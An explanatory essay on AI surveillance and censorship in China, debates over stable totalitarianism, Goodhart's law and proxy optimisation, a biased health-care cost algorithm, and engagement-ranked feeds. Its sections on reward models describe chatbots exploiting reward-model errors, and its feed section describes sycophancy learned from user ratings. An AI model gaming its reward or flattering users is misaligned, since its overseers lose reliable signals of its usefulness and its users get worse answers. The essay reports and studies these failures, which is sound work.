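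In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether AI reduces protest. They collected 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, and matched them with 28,023 contracts between public security agencies and face-recognition companies. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below a province) rose by one standard deviation, local police increased their purchases of face recognition by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. The police also bought more high-resolution cameras.

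It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced protests. Police buy the software where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could wrongly suggest that face recognition causes protests. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to avoid this problem. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, conditions such as thunder and poor visibility affect whether a local protest breaks out. The police don't control the weather, so it changes the chance of unrest more or less at random.

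The same push produced less unrest in prefectures whose police already had more face recognition. AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools showed no such link, which makes it less likely that unrest was lower simply because those prefectures were richer or more modern.

This is the best available evidence that AI surveillance suppresses protest, but the unrest data comes from news reports, and local governments that invest in surveillance might also be better at keeping protests out of the news. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally tolerated reports of local unrest, and that other sources give similar counts. They also caution against concluding that China's stability comes mainly from AI.

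Events after 2020 support that caution. In November 2022 a fire killed ten people in Ürümqi, the capital of the heavily monitored Xinjiang region, and many people blamed the covid restrictions. Protests spread to Shanghai, Beijing and other cities. Police reportedly used phone data and face recognition to trace participants. Within weeks, the government dropped most of its covid restrictions. Surveillance made protesting riskier but did not prevent the protests or their apparent success.

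Police purchases also strengthened the industry. A company was producing about 49% more software within two years of a first contract that followed local unrest, much of it for ordinary customers, and it was three times as likely to start exporting. Governments in other countries that face protests can therefore buy a product that Chinese police paid to develop.

### The police platform in Xinjiang

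Xinjiang is an extreme example of a government combining surveillance with mass detention. Between January 2018 and February 2019, Human Rights Watch (2019) reverse engineered the mobile app that officials there used to connect to a police system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. According to SecurityWeek, the platform drew on face-recognition cameras, devices that detect nearby Wi-Fi equipment, police checkpoints, bank records and home visits.

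Human Rights Watch's *How Mass Surveillance Works* (2019) explains that the platform combined these records and flagged people it classed as potentially threatening. The grounds included using too much electricity, leaving home by the back door, avoiding the neighbours and having WhatsApp on a phone. An official then received instructions through the app to investigate and report back. Much of this process used simple "if this, then that" rules, with no sophisticated prediction.

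According to a leaked police bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the platform produced the names of 24,412 "suspicious" people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the government's term for the camps, and placed 706 in criminal detention. The fact that they detained about two-thirds of the people named mainly reflects how little evidence they needed to lock someone up, rather than the platform's accuracy. Human Rights Watch cites credible estimates that the camps held up to a million people, out of about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims in the region.

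The software was only partly responsible for the detentions. The government had also built checkpoints, recruited large numbers of police and sent officials to stay in people's homes, and it would probably have detained many people using paper lists. The software made it easier to apply the same suspicions to everyone in the region, but officials still had to enter much of the data by hand and visit the people it flagged. That work is now easier to automate.

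### Language models for monitoring and censorship

Traditional censorship software looks for forbidden words, which Chinese internet users have become good at avoiding. A language model can recognise a complaint that contains none of them. In March 2025 the news site TechCrunch described a leaked dataset of 133,000 examples for a system that used a language model to find sensitive content. The examples included a business owner's complaint about police who extorted money, a report of rural poverty, and commentary that hinted at a regime's collapse with an old idiom about monkeys scattering when the tree falls. Nobody has established who built the system or how widely it ran.

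OpenAI also reported in February 2025 that it had banned the accounts of a group that used ChatGPT to debug and promote a tool for searching sites such as X and Telegram for calls to protest against China. OpenAI could not verify the group's claim that it sent its findings to Chinese embassies and intelligence agents. In October OpenAI reported that another banned user had asked for help with a proposal to track "high-risk" Uyghurs by comparing travel bookings with police records. In December the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a security think tank, found that Chinese institutions were building models to monitor opinion in Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages.

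OpenAI's February 2026 report suggests that intimidating critics still takes many people. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to edit progress reports on a campaign to intimidate critics abroad. Those progress reports described hundreds of operators and thousands of fake accounts.

Chatbots also allow censorship before people know there is something to look for. Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu (2026) asked several models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot refused to answer about a third, while models from OpenAI and Meta refused fewer than 3%. Someone who gets an incomplete answer from a chatbot may have no reason to look further, whereas someone who finds a blocked web page at least knows that the page exists.

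Most of this evidence comes from leaks and from users who discussed their work with an American chatbot. It shows that Chinese agencies and contractors want language models for monitoring and are building them, but it contains little information about how well the models work.

### Could a tyranny become permanent?

Every tyranny so far either has ended or is still young. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether this was inevitable or a matter of luck.

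Nazi Germany lasted less than thirteen years before it lost a war. The Soviet Union and China became less oppressive after Stalin and Mao died, because their successors wanted something different. In a passage quoted on Econlib (2005), Caplan concludes that succession is the key to how long a regime lasts. As long as freer and richer countries exist, future leaders will see them and may lose faith in their own system.

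Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last at least a thousand years, as he recalled on Econlib (2008). Spread evenly, that is about 0.5% a century. His chapter lowers the figure to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and raises it to 25% if only one country remains. He admits these are guesses, but they show that he worries far more about a world without rival states than about any particular surveillance tool.

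Clare (2024) applies the argument to AI in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile for the career advice charity 80,000 Hours. Using a highly simplified calculation, Clare puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%. Clare argues that advanced AI could weaken outside competition and internal resistance, and ease the problem of succession. Ordinary surveillance affects some of these much more than others.

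The Chinese evidence suggests that surveillance affects revolt most directly, but a regime can watch its people closely and still fall. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff, roughly one for every 180 inhabitants, and a large network of informers. It knew a great deal about the opposition in 1989. The government still fell, partly because Moscow would not send troops to save it and partly because the security forces in Leipzig did not fire on a crowd of about 70,000.

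AI could make that kind of defection less likely by reducing the number of people whose cooperation a ruler needs. Beraja and colleagues found that police agencies with more face recognition later hired fewer officers and moved towards skilled desk jobs, which don't require facing a crowd. But a smaller staff gives each remaining engineer and commander more power to sabotage the system or seize it.

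A ruler who wants surveillance of everyone also has to trust the people who run it. Officials can turn the tools on each other or misuse them against the public. In 2012 the New York Times reported that the powerful Chinese politician Bo Xilai had run a wiretapping operation that reached a phone call with President Hu Jintao. In 2022, officials in Zhengzhou gave 1,317 bank customers false red covid codes, which restricted their movements and kept many of them from protesting about their frozen savings. After a public outcry, the authorities punished five officials.

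Succession is harder to automate. Surveillance can help a leader find disloyal heirs, but it can't keep the leader alive or ensure that an heir will want the same things. Clare suggests that a regime might encode its ideology in a lasting AI system that would keep governing. That would require far more than ordinary surveillance software, and people would still have to obey the system after the regime's founder died. North Korea has managed two successions since 1948 with little help from AI, by keeping power in one family and isolating the population.

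Surveillance protects governments least from outside pressure, because it can't stop a foreign army. On this point, Clare's argument depends on AI giving one state a decisive military or economic lead. Censorship could, however, make it harder for people to compare their country with freer ones, a comparison Caplan considers very important.

Watching people more also doesn't necessarily help rulers understand them better. Karpa describes how a government that censors the press and manipulates elections doesn't know what its citizens really think. Surveillance can partly fill that gap, but it also makes people hide their opinions. A model trained on their cautious posts may wrongly indicate that everyone is content. In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue that AI could therefore reinforce an autocrat's mistakes. This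 seems plausible for public opinion, but less so for location data, since people can't easily fake where they are.

Many closely watched societies have stayed free. Karpa cites a 2019 count in which more than half of advanced democracies used AI surveillance. Neither London's cameras nor American agencies' purchases of personal data have ended elections or a critical press. Surveillance seems to strengthen whatever government controls it, so it is most dangerous where courts and elections are already weak. The danger in a free country is that a later government could inherit the cameras and databases.

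### Bostrom's case for surveillance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that extensive surveillance might prevent a catastrophe. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) he compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. If anyone could have made a nuclear bomb in a kitchen from ordinary materials, he argues, a few among billions of people would have wanted to use one.

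If such a technology appeared, deterrence would fail against people who didn't mind dying, and punishment would come too late, so governments would have to stop every attempt in advance. Bostrom imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings and alerts a human officer when someone seems to be making a weapon. He argues that in a vulnerable world the alternative might be worse, though he doesn't recommend building the panopticon now and acknowledges that it could help a despot.

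Caplan objects that a world government meant to handle catastrophic risks could be more dangerous than the risks themselves. He warned in 2008 that people who want one could easily be preparing the way for totalitarianism. *Stable totalitarianism* likewise lists global monitoring among the safety measures that might lead to totalitarianism. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of mainstream research on existential risk, objects to the field's apparent technological determinism, the belief that technology develops on a course nobody can change. Bostrom's urn metaphor is open to that criticism because societies can decide which research to fund and which to restrict. Bostrom does discuss slowing dangerous research, but doubts that it would be enough.

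The panopticon would also have to be extremely accurate. If 100 people a year tried to destroy civilisation and the system caught each with 99% probability, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63% a year. To bring that down to 1%, the system could miss only about one attempt in 10,000. If each of eight billion tags also gave one false alert every ten years, officers would have to check about 2.2 million of them a day.

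Surveillance could still reduce the risk if very few people made the attempt, or if it worked alongside other barriers. For many weapons, though, governments could watch the scarce ingredients instead of the whole population. For example, someone trying to make a dangerous virus may need to order DNA, and the companies that sell it can check both the sequence and the customer.

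## What happens when a system optimises a stand-in for the real goal

Organisations also use AI to decide who gets medical help, a loan or a job interview. The designer has to define a good decision for the software, but what people really want is usually hard to measure. For example, a hospital wants to help the patients who need it most, but its database records spending rather than need, so the designer uses spending as a proxy.

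*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives the example of science, where institutions count citations because nobody can put a number on being a good scientist. People often use a stand-in because they lack the time or money to measure the real goal. Journal editors would like to know whether a finding will hold up before they publish it, but as *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* points out, that information doesn't exist yet. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares AI designers to people who draft contracts, since neither can write down everything they want.

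Proxies often work well until someone optimises them, a problem known as Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 article on monetary policy that statistical patterns tend to break down once people try to use them for control. The law's best-known wording, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

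### Four ways a proxy can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four mechanisms, which often occur together.

Regressional failure happens because the proxy is only loosely related to the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest candidates are unlikely to be the best players, because height doesn't measure speed or skill. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is also fairly easy to allow for, since a coach who knows how loosely height and ability are related can expect less of the tallest recruits than their height suggests.

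Extremal failure happens when optimisation reaches conditions in which the usual relationship between the stand-in and the goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may be accurate in ordinary weather but read too low in winds beyond its design limit. An engineer who uses it to predict storm damage will badly underestimate the damage from a hurricane. This failure is harder to anticipate because there is no sign of it in the ordinary data.

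In causal failure, acting on the proxy changes its relationship to the goal. A company might plan a wind farm using accurate measurements of the wind at a site. If it builds enough windmills there, they slow the wind, and the measurements no longer apply.

Adversarial failure involves other people with goals of their own. In a well-known story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. The social scientist Donald Campbell argued similarly that the more heavily people use a statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it.

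*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful, and that regressional failure doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection is a good one, because Goodhart described relationships that collapse under pressure, whereas choosing players by height leaves the relationship between height and skill unchanged. But the results are disappointing in either case, so most later work includes both kinds of failure.

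### A school that counts only maths

Suppose a school divides 100 hours between maths and music, with a hours for maths and b hours for music. The value to its pupils is √a + √b. The square roots represent diminishing returns, since pupils learn more in the first ten hours of a subject than in the last ten. A league table counts only maths, so the school's proxy is √a.

| Hours of maths (a) | Hours of music (b) | Proxy, √a | Value, √a + √b |
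|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 3.16 | 12.65 |
| 25 | 75 | 5.00 | 13.66 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 60 | 40 | 7.75 | 14.07 |
| 90 | 10 | 9.49 | 12.65 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

A school that starts with 10 hours of maths and follows the league table will improve at first. Value peaks at 14.14 when the hours are equal, and the proxy at that point is 7.07. If the school continues until it teaches only maths, the proxy rises to 10 but value falls to 10, lower than when the school began.

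The damage also comes late. Moving from 50 to 60 hours of maths lowers value by only 0.07, which nobody would notice, but moving from 90 to 100 hours lowers it by 2.65 and adds just 0.51 to the proxy.

Value never falls below 10 in this example, because music at worst contributes nothing. But people can't do without some goods, such as sleep. If b is sleep instead of music, a logarithm describes its value better than a square root, because no amount of maths makes up for having no sleep. If value is ln a + ln b, an even split gives 7.82. Cutting b to 1 reduces this to 4.60, and each further tenfold cut takes away about another 2.30, without limit. Together, those further cuts can raise the proxy, ln a, by only 0.01.

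### Why an incomplete objective can be so costly

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that the same thing happens in a much wider class of cases. In its model, people want more of several attributes of the world, but limited resources force trade-offs. They give a machine a proxy that includes only some of those attributes, and the machine keeps changing the world to increase the proxy's value.

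The model has two main results. The first is that if the process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible level, which is why music ends at zero hours. If a missing attribute were above its minimum, the machine could reduce it a little, use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes, and score higher, so the process would not have settled.

The other result is that optimisation will eventually push value below any level, however low, if two conditions hold. First, a missing attribute must be able to fall far enough, as sleep can in the logarithmic example but music can't in the other. Second, a large enough change in any direction must make the world either impossible or undesirable, which diminishing returns combined with rising costs typically ensure. When the second condition fails, a machine can pursue some incomplete proxies for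 ever without permanently lowering value.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content recommender that has four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. They tried every pair of attributes as the proxy, and each time the overall value eventually fell below its starting level.

The theorem assumes that the machine optimises until nothing more can be gained, using a proxy that nobody ever changes. Real systems often stop much earlier because the budget runs out or the software isn't good enough. The trade-offs become unavoidable only when no resources are idle, so a badly run hospital may be able to cut waiting times without making anything else worse. The theorem gives no timescale, so it can't be used to predict whether a particular system will do serious damage in a week or in a century. It does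 show that a better optimiser can make the result worse when the objective is incomplete.

The remedies come from relaxing these assumptions. One is to stop the machine from affecting anything the proxy leaves out. If the school may not cut music, any gain in maths is a real gain, although it has to come from time the school was wasting. But a designer who could list everything worth protecting could have put it all in the proxy.

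The other remedy is to keep updating the proxy. At each review, people choose the attributes where extra resources would currently do the most good. With 10 hours of maths and 90 of music, moving an hour from music to maths adds about 0.16 to value and subtracts about 0.05, so the proxy should count maths for now. Once the hours are equal, the gain and loss are equal too, and the school should stop moving hours. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such updates can guarantee improvement if the machine doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. People must also remain able to make the updates. If the machine could waste resources, it might sacrifice all the music for a tiny gain in maths, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately.

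In the model, combining both remedies leads to the best possible outcome. Wiener gave similar advice about the bottle factory, whose owner needed both a better instruction and a way to intervene in time.

### When the proxy is right on average

A proxy can also include everything that matters but measure it with error. Suppose an employer scores job applicants with a test, and each score is the applicant's ability plus luck. Ability and luck are independent, and both are normally distributed (a bell curve) with mean zero and equal variance.

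The expected ability of someone with a given score is then half the score. Ability and luck add up to the score and have the same distribution, so we have no reason to attribute more of the score to one than to the other. More generally, the expected share due to ability is the variance of ability divided by the variance of the scores. If the variance of luck were three times that of ability, the share would be a quarter.

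Measured in standard deviations of ability, the top scorer among 1,000 applicants would score about 4.6 and have an expected ability of 2.3. The top scorer among a million would score about 6.9 and have an expected ability of 3.4. The employer should always expect the top scorer's ability to be lower than their score, but testing more applicants still finds better people.

This changes if the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme errors are rare but much less rare than under a bell curve. Suppose scores normally vary by a few points, but a data-entry fault adds 100 points to one application in every 1,000. An employer who takes the top tenth of a million applicants still does reasonably well, because only about one in 100 of those chosen is there by mistake. But if the employer takes only the top 1,000, all of them have faulty scores, and their average ability is no better than that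 of the whole million.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this. If the errors are independent of value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the required score rises, expected value returns to the average for the whole population, so selection eventually produces no gain. If the errors have a light enough tail and value has no upper limit, expected value rises without limit.

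Developers often train a chatbot to score well on a reward model, which is software that predicts which answers people will prefer. To limit the damage from mistakes in the reward model, they penalise the chatbot for moving too far from its original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues showed that this penalty may not help when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few are enormous. If the reward model mistakenly gives a million points to one in every 10,000 replies, the chatbot's average score rises by 100, while nearly all of its behaviour stays the same. The chatbot can score extremely well without becoming any more useful.

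When they examined two openly available reward models, the scores appeared to have light tails. That is mildly reassuring, but their reassuring result also assumes that errors are independent of value, and they think real errors probably aren't. If only mediocre applicants have unreliable scores, for example, the highest scores will mostly go to lucky mediocre applicants, even without a heavy tail. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes another way errors might depend on value. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to favour length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better.

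### How mild can Goodhart's law be?

Optimising an imperfect proxy is sometimes nearly harmless. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation of the proxy is useless and strong when it does harm. They measure this by the correlation between proxy and goal among only the options that score highest on the proxy. If the errors are normally distributed, that correlation falls towards zero, but extremely slowly.

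How far a proxy can safely be optimised depends heavily on the type of error. Suppose the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.99. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough formula for normal errors, one could safely select as few as about one candidate in 50 billion. For errors with heavy tails, they suggest taking no fewer than the top 14%. If the correlation is 0.9, the heavy-tailed limit rises to the top 49%, and safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. These are rules of thumb from a simple model, but they show that a high overall correlation is poor evidence that a proxy is safe to optimise.

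Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, add a "benign" case, in which the score and the goal are no longer correlated among the top scorers but the goal keeps improving. The employer's test is close to this case, because the order of the ten best scores is a poor guide to which of the ten is most able, but as a group they are still better than the people below them. Majka and El-Mhamdi found that with normal distributions this holds even when the errors depend on the goal, as long as the goal varies more than the errors do.

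*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises earlier findings that optimising a stand-in remains useful when the real value has a heavier tail than the stand-in's error. If a few songs are vastly more popular than the rest and a record company's forecasts are only slightly wrong, the songs with the highest forecasts will mostly be real hits.

The most harmful cases combine heavy-tailed errors with dependence between error and value. In one example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, the candidates with the least value tend to have the largest errors, much as the worst investment funds might publish the most exaggerated accounts. Choosing the candidates with the highest scores then drives value towards its minimum. In this model, value unexpectedly falls faster when the errors have a somewhat lighter tail, so a heavier tail doesn't always mean more danger.

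Designers rarely know which case they are in, because that depends on the most extreme errors, which a test on ordinary data is least likely to contain. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest studying how common heavy tails are in practice and combining several proxies, so that errors in one are less likely to determine the result.

### Health-care cost as a measure of need

The best-known measured case is an algorithm used in American health care. Many health systems run programmes that give extra attention to patients with complex conditions. Places are limited, so they used commercial software to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product, which predicted each patient's future health-care costs and turned the prediction into a risk score.

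Outsiders seldom see how such software works, but according to MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, these researchers had the algorithm's scores, the data and objective used to produce them, and records of what later happened to the patients. The sample covered 100,009 patient-years, a measure that counts someone followed for two years twice. Patients at or above the 97th percentile of risk automatically qualified for the programme, and those between the 55th and 97th percentiles could join if their doctor agreed.

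The researchers compared Black and White patients who had the same score. If the score measured need, the two groups should have been about equally ill. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. Black patients made up 17.7% of those who qualified automatically, but the researchers calculated that the share would have been 46.5% without the bias.

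Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, so the score was fair as a prediction of cost. But Black patients had less access to treatment, so American health care spent less on them than on equally ill White patients. A Black patient with $5,000 in costs was therefore sicker, on average, than a White patient with the same costs. A designer who checked only the software's cost predictions would have found nothing wrong.

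This is a slightly unusual example of Goodhart's law, because the link between cost and need was distorted from the start, rather than breaking down once health systems began to rely on it. Sorting patients by cost turned an existing difference in spending into a difference in who received extra help. The error consistently disadvantaged one group, whereas random error would have affected both.

The researchers took the results to the manufacturer, which confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then developed a new prediction target that combined predicted costs with the number of active chronic conditions. By one measure, changing the target removed more than four-fifths of the bias without requiring a more advanced algorithm.

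The detailed findings are limited to one algorithm at one academic medical centre, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* emphasises. The manufacturer's national check makes it unlikely that the centre was an exception, but it doesn't show how large the disparity was in rival products. The researchers did describe predicting cost as typical of the industry.

### What later audits found

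The researchers released a version of their data with synthetic values to protect patients' privacy, and others have used it to look for further problems. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, tested the common belief that a model should use all available information. They trained one model to predict cost from 150 facts about each patient, including past costs, age, sex and race. A second model left these out and predicted cost from 128 facts about current health.

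They then checked how many of the selected patients had at least three chronic diseases the following year. The model with less information found more of these high-need patients, and more Black patients, however many places the programme had. Past spending helps predict future spending partly because it identifies people with good access to care, so a model meant to find illness would do better without it.

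The same problem can arise in criminal justice, where software predicts arrests because nobody can observe all crimes. If two people have the same arrest record but one lives in a more heavily policed area, that person is more likely to be arrested again, but has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence was more likely to lead to an arrest. Giving the software people's neighbourhoods would therefore improve its predictions of arrests but could worsen its predictions of crime. A test by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues shows that this can happen, but it can't establish how often, because they had to simulate the crimes.

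*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* found that a small sample can reveal a bad target. Using records for 1,024 patients, about 3% of the released data, its method detected a racial gap among high-risk patients when the target was cost. The gap disappeared when the target was chronic conditions. A hospital could run a check like this before buying software.

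*RISED* (2026), a framework for testing medical software before use, includes a check of this kind. It compares a model's ranking of patients with an independent measure of their need, with a target rank correlation of at least 0.70. The measure of need must differ from the quantity the model learned to predict, because otherwise a model trained to predict cost would pass by predicting cost well. Under the framework, a poor result doesn't by itself stop a hospital from using the model, but the hospital should find a better measure of need.

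Newer programmes have moved away from cost but still use proxies. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* describes one for people on Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes, that ranked patients by their predicted emergency visits and hospital stays over the next six months. This probably tracks illness more closely than spending does. But it still measures the use of care, so it could miss someone who is very ill and doesn't go to hospital.

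### Don't companies fix bad metrics?

Companies often change their metrics, and one that pursued a foolish target for long would lose money. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* describes regressional and extremal failures as mistakes of excessive optimisation that people should be able to avoid. The health-care case offers some support for this view, since the manufacturer helped correct its product after outsiders showed it the problem.

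This objection is strongest when the harm appears quickly and falls on whoever controls the metric. A supermarket whose software orders too much milk finds out within days and pays for the waste, so it has a strong reason to change the program. A weekly report on unsold bottles would have saved Wiener's factory owner. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's mathematical guarantee supports the objection too, because it depends on people updating the proxy before the system has changed too much.

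Feedback is less useful when it arrives late. If the school reviewed its move from 10 to 50 hours of maths, it would correctly conclude that pupils were better off. The head teacher might take this as a reason to continue, and the first losses would be too small to notice. If the harm takes years to appear, as it may with a child's education or a patient's health, the organisation could reach the end of the table where the losses are largest before its next useful review.

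Testing before release may not reveal the problem either. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender whose suggestions gradually changed what its user liked, and found that optimising it could become harmful. Old data can't show this, because the people in it never saw the new recommendations.

When a system harms people outside the organisation that runs it, even fast feedback may not reach those who could correct it. The patients whom the health-care algorithm passed over didn't know their scores and couldn't compare themselves with others. The health systems saw accurate cost predictions, and the manufacturer had satisfied customers. Independent researchers found the bias because they had obtained unusually detailed data. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, most of the harm similarly fell on the people who received wrongful debts.

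A company may also know about the harm and carry on. *Proxyeconomics* argues that any measure used to decide a competition becomes a target for the competitors. A school that protects its music lessons may fall in the league table and lose pupils to one that doesn't. No single school can fix this, although the body that publishes the table could start counting music.

Outside pressure therefore matters most where customers and managers don't suffer the consequences. Fierce Healthcare's *As AI adoption in healthcare grows, Senate lawmakers weigh regulation, payment approaches* reported that in 2024 the agency that runs Medicare, the American public insurance mainly for older people, told the private insurers in the scheme to make sure an algorithm does not create or worsen bias before they use it. Such a rule helps only if the insurer tests the algorithm against something better than the proxy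 it optimises. An insurer that checked only whether its software predicted costs equally well for every group would have approved the 2019 algorithm.

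## How feeds and chatbots tuned for approval affect their users

A social media feed or chatbot influences the people whose reactions the company uses to train it, whereas software that ranks patients by their past spending can't change what they spent. If a feed shows Anna a lot of angry posts, the company collects her reactions to them and trains the next version on those reactions.

### The loop of reaction and prediction

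Chatbots and click-driven feeds improve through much the same loop of prediction, response and retraining. The loop is easiest to see at Twitter, now called X, which published much of its ranking code in 2023. Milli, Carroll and colleagues explain in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) that a model estimated how likely a user was to react to each post in ten ways, such as replying, retweeting or spending at least two minutes on it. The published code multiplied each probability by a weight and added up the results. A like had a weight of 0.5, a retweet 1, a reply 13.5 and a report −369.

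Suppose a post about a friend's new job has a 5% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply. Those two reactions give it 0.5 × 0.05 + 13.5 × 0.005, or about 0.09 points. A provocative post with a 2% chance of each gets 0.28, so it ranks above the friend's news even though fewer people like it. Many of the replies may be insults, but the formula counts them the same as friendly ones.

Chatbot developers run a slower version of the loop. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company scores a model's replies to prompts using several reward signals, then adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. These signals can include users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

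A chatbot can also adapt without retraining, because it responds to what the user has just typed and may store details for later conversations. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) suggests that this gives a chatbot a tighter feedback loop than a feed has. A feed has to infer users' worries from their clicks, but users tell a chatbot about their worries directly, and it can ask for more detail. A chatbot can also write a new argument to answer a user's latest objection, while a feed mostly has to choose among existing posts. The paper presents this as a hypothesis, since nobody has measured whether chatbots influence people more as a result.

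Clicks, replies and ratings mostly record what someone wanted at that moment. They don't show whether the person was glad a month later, or how the advice affected other people, such as the sister Anna was complaining about.

### What engagement ranking selects

In February 2023 Milli and colleagues collected the top ten posts in the ranked feeds of 806 American Twitter users, along with the ten newest posts from accounts each user followed. The users then answered questions about all the posts, shown in random order. Differences between the two sets of posts are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary. By convention, a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

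Posts from Twitter's ranked feed expressed more anger (0.47) and more hostility towards political opponents (0.24) than posts from the chronological feed, and left readers feeling worse about their own political opponents (0.17). Users said they slightly preferred the ranked posts overall (0.06), but they liked the ranked feed's political posts less than those in the chronological feed (0.18).

Ranking posts by what users say they want may not solve the problem. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the same posts by users' stated preferences, there was less anger and partisanship, mostly because posts from the other political side disappeared, along with attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents remained about as common. The researchers had only about twenty posts per user to choose from, so a company with millions of posts might find civil ones from the other side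 that people would be happy to read.

### Do feeds change what people think?

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested for a lasting change in feelings about political opponents, rather than a reaction just after reading a post. They used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of American volunteers in the summer of 2024. A language model flagged political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, including partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days and then reordered them for a week, and 1,256 people completed the study.

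In one experiment the extension pushed flagged posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91% compared with a control group. Participants felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. In the other experiment the extension added flagged posts, and participants felt 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change to about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. Both estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the warming runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate.

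Neither experiment measurably changed how often people visited X, how long they stayed or how much they liked and shared. A company might therefore be able to show fewer hostile posts without losing much business, although a larger study might detect a modest loss. The flagged posts also drew no more engagement than moderate political posts, which complicates the usual explanation that anger spreads because it is engaging. But political posts drew more engagement than other posts, and about a third of those in these feeds were hostile enough to be flagged. A formula that favours political posts would therefore also show users many hostile ones.

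In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's ranked feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Among the 1,206 who had been using the chronological feed, the views of those who switched to the ranked one moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on policy and current events. For example, 25.2% of them thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Their party allegiance and their feelings about the other party didn't measurably change.

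Switching the ranking off had no comparable effect on people who already used it. Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason. The ranked feed led people who switched to it to follow conservative activists, whose posts they would have kept seeing in a chronological feed. By the end of the experiment, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched.

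It is unclear whether anyone at X intended this. Elon Musk had owned the company for several months by then, but an earlier study had found that Twitter's ranking favoured right-wing posts before he bought it, so an accidental side effect is plausible.

The largest experiments found almost no change in attitudes. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, and moved some of them to a chronological feed for three months. Those people spent much less time on the platforms, but Guess and colleagues reported in 2023 that their polarisation, political knowledge and other attitudes didn't detectably change. A companion experiment on Facebook cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third and also found no change in attitudes.

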